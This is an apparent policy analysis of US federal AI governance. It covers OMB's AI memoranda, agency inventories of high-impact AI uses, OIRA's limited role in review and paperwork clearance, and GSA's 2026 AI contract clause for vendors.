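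OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 AI uses, of which agencies classified 445 (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024 they had classified 351 (16.5%) as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It published this figure on April 15, so it may have missed some of that month's updates. Agencies may also have put safeguards in place without reporting them. The inventories, which agencies fill in themselves, are the public's main way to check whether the safeguards exist.

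The falling share of risky uses is weak evidence that agencies became more lenient, partly because the inventory grew so much. NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425, mainly by reporting research projects that it had previously left out. Following the same systems from one year to the next is more informative. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses and found that 175 of those flagged as risky in 2024 kept the label in 2025 and 32 lost it, while eight others gained it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

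Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many tools that have little influence on the decision.

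### Continuity or weaker protection?

The White House announced in 2025 that the new memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", in the words of the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*. A 2025 Brookings commentary found the continuity more striking than the change. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argued that OMB had moved from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards, and that the extra discretion would make people's protection vary by agency.

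Some of the evidence on both sides is wrong about waivers. Langevin described M-25-21's test for granting them as more permissive than M-24-10's, but the wording is the same. Brookings treated the duty to publish waivers as new, although M-24-10 already required agencies to publish them. Waivers seem to have been rare. FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories did not mention them, and that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use, though the department did not class the tool it covered as high-impact.

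Brookings is right about how agencies manage AI internally. The new administration kept the officers, boards, inventories and most of the testing, and an agency that had complied with M-24-10 would have had little new to set up. Langevin's case is stronger for the people on whom agencies use AI. They lost the right to be told that AI had contributed to a decision against them and the chance to ask for a human instead, and agencies no longer have to look for groups that a system serves badly. M-25-21 keeps appeals, but people who don't know that AI was involved may not think to challenge it. Other laws sometimes require agencies to explain a decision, which reduces the loss, but the explanation may not have to mention AI.

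## Where did OIRA figure in the memoranda, and where did it not?

M-24-10, M-24-18 and M-25-21 do not mention OIRA or Executive Order 12866, the order under which OIRA reviews regulations. They do name other parts of OMB. In M-24-18, OMB told the Federal CIO and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy to set up a working group on recurring problems in buying AI. Agencies also had to consult the procurement administrator before letting a vendor restrict the sharing of its prices with other agencies. Some of OIRA's work appears in the three memoranda under OMB's name.

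### Why the memoranda needed no regulatory review

Executive Order 12866 applies to regulations, which it defines as agency statements intended to have the force of law. Section 3(d) excludes rules limited to "agency organization, management, or personnel matters". Instructions to appoint a Chief AI Officer, keep an inventory and test software fall under management. A memorandum that creates no rights or obligations for the public may not count as a regulation at all.

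This explanation is an inference, because OMB does not cite the exemption in M-24-10, M-24-18 or M-25-21. When a commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using non-compliant AI, OMB cited the two AI acts and its general power over information technology. Those laws explain why OMB can give agencies instructions, but not why OIRA didn't have to review the instructions first. OMB's place in the Executive Office of the President doesn't explain it either, because the executive order takes its definition of "agency" from the same law as the memoranda, and that definition includes the Executive Office.

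The exemption is easiest to apply to the parts about officers, boards and inventories. It is a little harder to apply to M-24-10's requirement that agencies notify people when AI had helped to deny them benefits, because those people are outside the government. But the memorandum gave them no way to enforce the requirement, so it remained an instruction to agencies about their own conduct. In M-24-18, OMB extended this disclaimer to companies, stating that the memorandum created no rights or obligations "for contractors or the public".

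As a result, OMB did not have to produce the cost-benefit analysis that an economically significant rule needs. M-24-10 required agencies to weigh the benefits and risks of each risky AI system, but it did not estimate what the safeguards would cost across the government.

### Who did the work

OMB director Shalanda Young signed the 2024 memoranda, and her successor Russell Vought signed the 2025 ones. The director normally signs OMB memoranda, so the signatures are little evidence of who drafted them. The CIO's office is the most likely drafter. It listed both 2024 memoranda as its own, and Greg Barbaccia, the Federal CIO, spoke for the 2025 ones when the White House announced them.

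OMB is also responsible for the Chief AI Officer Council, where agencies' AI officers coordinate their work. Under M-24-10, OMB was to coordinate agencies through an interagency council, together with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. M-25-21 specified that OMB's director, or a senior OMB official the director picks, would chair the council. Its members include the Chief AI Officers of the largest agencies and representatives of the science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council expires in April 2030 unless the director extends it.

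M-25-21 does not specify which senior official should chair the council, so the director could pick OIRA's administrator. But the council's work of producing shared templates, technical resources and examples of good uses of AI is closer to the CIO's work than to OIRA's.

The memoranda's texts show that OIRA had no formal role, but its staff may still have read the drafts and influenced them. OMB consulted other agencies throughout the writing of M-24-18, as the Advancing American AI Act required, and could easily have asked its own offices too. There is no public log of such conversations like the one OIRA keeps for regulatory review, and we can't tell from the texts whether OIRA had any influence.

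### The comments on the draft of M-24-10

OMB published its November 2023 draft with eight questions for commenters. A few people asked for more than the five weeks allowed, but OMB refused, saying the comments it had received were already numerous, varied and detailed.

Some plain-text copies of OMB's response appear to give the number of submissions as 2,082 instead of 208, because the mark for footnote 2 comes directly after "208". According to the footnote, a few submissions are not online because they contained private information, such as social security numbers, or because their authors withdrew them.

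Some commenters worried that Chief AI Officers would have too much freedom to waive the safeguards. They suggested time limits, periodic reviews or abolishing waivers. OMB kept the waivers but required the officers to certify each year that every waiver was still justified, and to publish a summary of each one. It also added a requirement to share custom-built AI code, and moved the lists of uses presumed to be risky into an appendix, where they would be easier to update. It rejected a proposal to sort AI into several tiers of risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, because it considered its own approach more streamlined.

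Although this process resembled rulemaking, OMB itself wrote the draft, judged the comments and approved the final text. By contrast, the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for AI developers had to pass OIRA's review before the public saw it.

OMB's January 2024 request for information on privacy impact assessments, in which agencies describe in writing how a system collects, uses and protects personal information, was closer to OIRA's usual work. OIRA oversees federal privacy policy, so it probably led that request. M-25-21 advises agencies to refer to any relevant privacy impact assessment when they assess a high-impact use of AI, and cites OMB's 2003 privacy guidance. By revising that guidance, OMB could change what agencies write about AI without amending M-25-21.

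### Surveying the people affected by AI

OIRA's clearest indirect role is paperwork clearance, the approval that agencies need before putting the same questions to ten or more members of the public. M-24-10 required agencies to consult communities affected by rights-impacting AI, and suggested methods such as user testing, feedback forms, public hearings and meetings with unions. A footnote encourages agencies to ask OMB whether they need clearance for these consultations. M-25-21 has nearly the same footnote. Both refer to "OMB clearance", which OIRA handles.

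Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to know what patients think of the software that reads their chest scans. It probably needs clearance to send 500 of them the same questionnaire, but not to hold a public meeting where people can say whatever they like, because there it is not asking everyone the same questions.

Clearance can take months because the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires the agency to take comments on its questions for 60 days, and OMB then to allow another 30 days for comments before it decides. An agency in a hurry to deploy a system therefore has a reason to choose a hearing over a survey, even when a survey would reach more of the people affected. OIRA can also ask for changes to the questions, which gives it some influence over what an agency learns about its own AI.

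That influence probably shrank in 2025, because M-25-21 requires less consultation and only recommends the various methods. Agencies that conduct fewer surveys need clearance less often.

This work is also reflected in M-24-10, where OMB told agencies not to make appeals needlessly hard for people and to follow its guidance on calculating "administrative burden", the time and effort that official procedures require of the public. Agencies make the same kind of estimate when they apply for paperwork clearance. M-25-21 keeps the instruction in more general terms.

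### Information quality and private companies' AI

Both memoranda on using AI cite M-19-15, OMB's 2019 guidance on the Information Quality Act. That law requires agencies to have standards for the information they publish and a way for people to request corrections. OIRA handles information quality for OMB, as it does privacy.

OMB cites M-19-15 for different purposes in the two memoranda. In M-24-10, OMB cited it where agencies had to document the quality of the data used to build, test and run an AI system. In M-25-21, OMB cites it in a general reminder to follow the standards for publishing information, so the citation concerns what an agency releases. If an agency used AI to produce a public report on hospital safety, for example, the report would have to meet the usual standards for accuracy, whether or not the use was high-impact.

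M-25-21 excludes agencies' regulation of other people's AI from its scope. Footnote 6, attached to that exclusion, refers agencies to M-21-06, OMB's 2020 guidance, for advice on private-sector AI. M-21-06 names OIRA as the coordinator of significant draft rules on AI. M-24-10 has the same exclusion without the footnote. The footnote gives OIRA no new powers, but it shows that OMB still considered the 2020 guidance current in 2025.

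M-24-10 linked agencies' use of AI to their policymaking on it by calling for Chief AI Officers to share relevant information with the officials in their agency who were making AI policy. A Chief AI Officer who had seen diagnostic software fail in a hospital could warn colleagues who were drafting a rule on such software. M-25-21 does not list this among the officer's duties, though nothing in it prevents such conversations.

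### When contract terms become rules

The separation between OMB's two functions is weakest in procurement, because a memorandum can affect companies through their contracts with agencies. M-24-18 directed agencies to require vendors, as far as practicable, to have a process for reporting serious AI incidents within 72 hours, or another period suited to the severity. This duty applied to a vendor only once it signed a contract containing the term.

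To put the same term in contracts across the government, it can change the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main set of rules on federal purchasing. The FAR Council, which is in charge of the regulation, consists of OMB's procurement policy administrator and the heads of the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA. Changes to the FAR are rules, and OIRA can review the significant ones. Executive Order 12866 exempts most rules on military functions, but not procurement regulations. OMB's procurement office can therefore help write a rule that OIRA, also part of OMB, then reviews.

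In M-24-18, OMB planned to work with the FAR Council and other groups to "determine the need and form" of further policy, but it did not commit to changing the FAR. Two years later, there was still no acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). M-25-21 covers that use, since the AI is the agency's own, but a losing bidder cannot enforce the memorandum. A bidder can challenge an award that breaks the acquisition regulations, which may be one reason to want a rule.

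### GSA's AI clause

GSA buys products and services for the rest of the government and has its own supplement to the FAR. In 2026 it wrote a standard contract clause on AI through an unusual process.

GSA released the first draft of the clause on March 6. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explained that GSA used the process for updating its Schedule contracts, through which many agencies buy commercial products, rather than ordinary rulemaking, and at first gave companies just two weeks to comment. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited M-25-22, an OMB memorandum about agencies' purchasing, in its definition of "American AI systems". It would have put part of that memorandum into contracts that bind companies.

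On June 17, GSA asked for comments on a revised version and opened a docket for them, as the trade group Association for Competitive Technology (2026) noted in its submission. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. On September 28 it announced the final clause, which took effect on October 19, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington.

The final clause covers government purchases of large language models that handle government data, and of products in which such a model is an important feature. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that they must also tell the government within seven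 days about changes that materially increase bias or weaken a model's safeguards, and that the government can suspend use of the model at any time.

In response to the comments, GSA removed most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from the clause. The phrase comes from Executive Order 14319, which M-26-04 carries out. GSA also removed a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model. The revised clause instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model give accurate and objective answers and indicate uncertainty. It keeps much of the order's truth-seeking principle but makes ideological neutrality something the government may test for. Commenting gave companies a chance to weaken the contract terms, although M-26-04 was addressed only to agencies.

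GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA's July instructions allow deviations to add language required by an executive order or "OMB memorandum" (GSA, 2026), so a deviation can put OMB's policy into contracts before the regulation changes. Will described the clause as essentially policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. But a GSA spokesperson told her that the agency had been collaborative "throughout this rulemaking process", so even GSA did not strictly distinguish policy from rulemaking.

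It is unclear whether OIRA reviewed the clause. Neither Will nor Wiley mentions a review in describing how GSA adopted the clause, but this is weak evidence that none took place, since reporters and lawyers may have left it out. The legal position is also uncertain. GSA could argue that a deviation is an instruction to its contracting officers and therefore internal management. A company could answer that a standard clause in so many contracts affects it much as a regulation would.

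Wiley expects a formal rulemaking with publication in the Federal Register. The draft rule would have to go to OIRA if it were significant, for instance because it raised novel policy issues. Will reported that GSA had not announced any dates.

The other way OIRA could become involved is through paperwork clearance, which does not require a formal rulemaking. A different clause, used under a deviation, requires contractors to supply information and reports. According to GSA, the FAR Council was seeking OMB's clearance for that clause on behalf of every agency using it. The AI clause also requires contractors to send notices and collect statements from subcontractors. If those count as standard requests for information, OIRA would have to approve them even if it never reviewed the clause as a rule.
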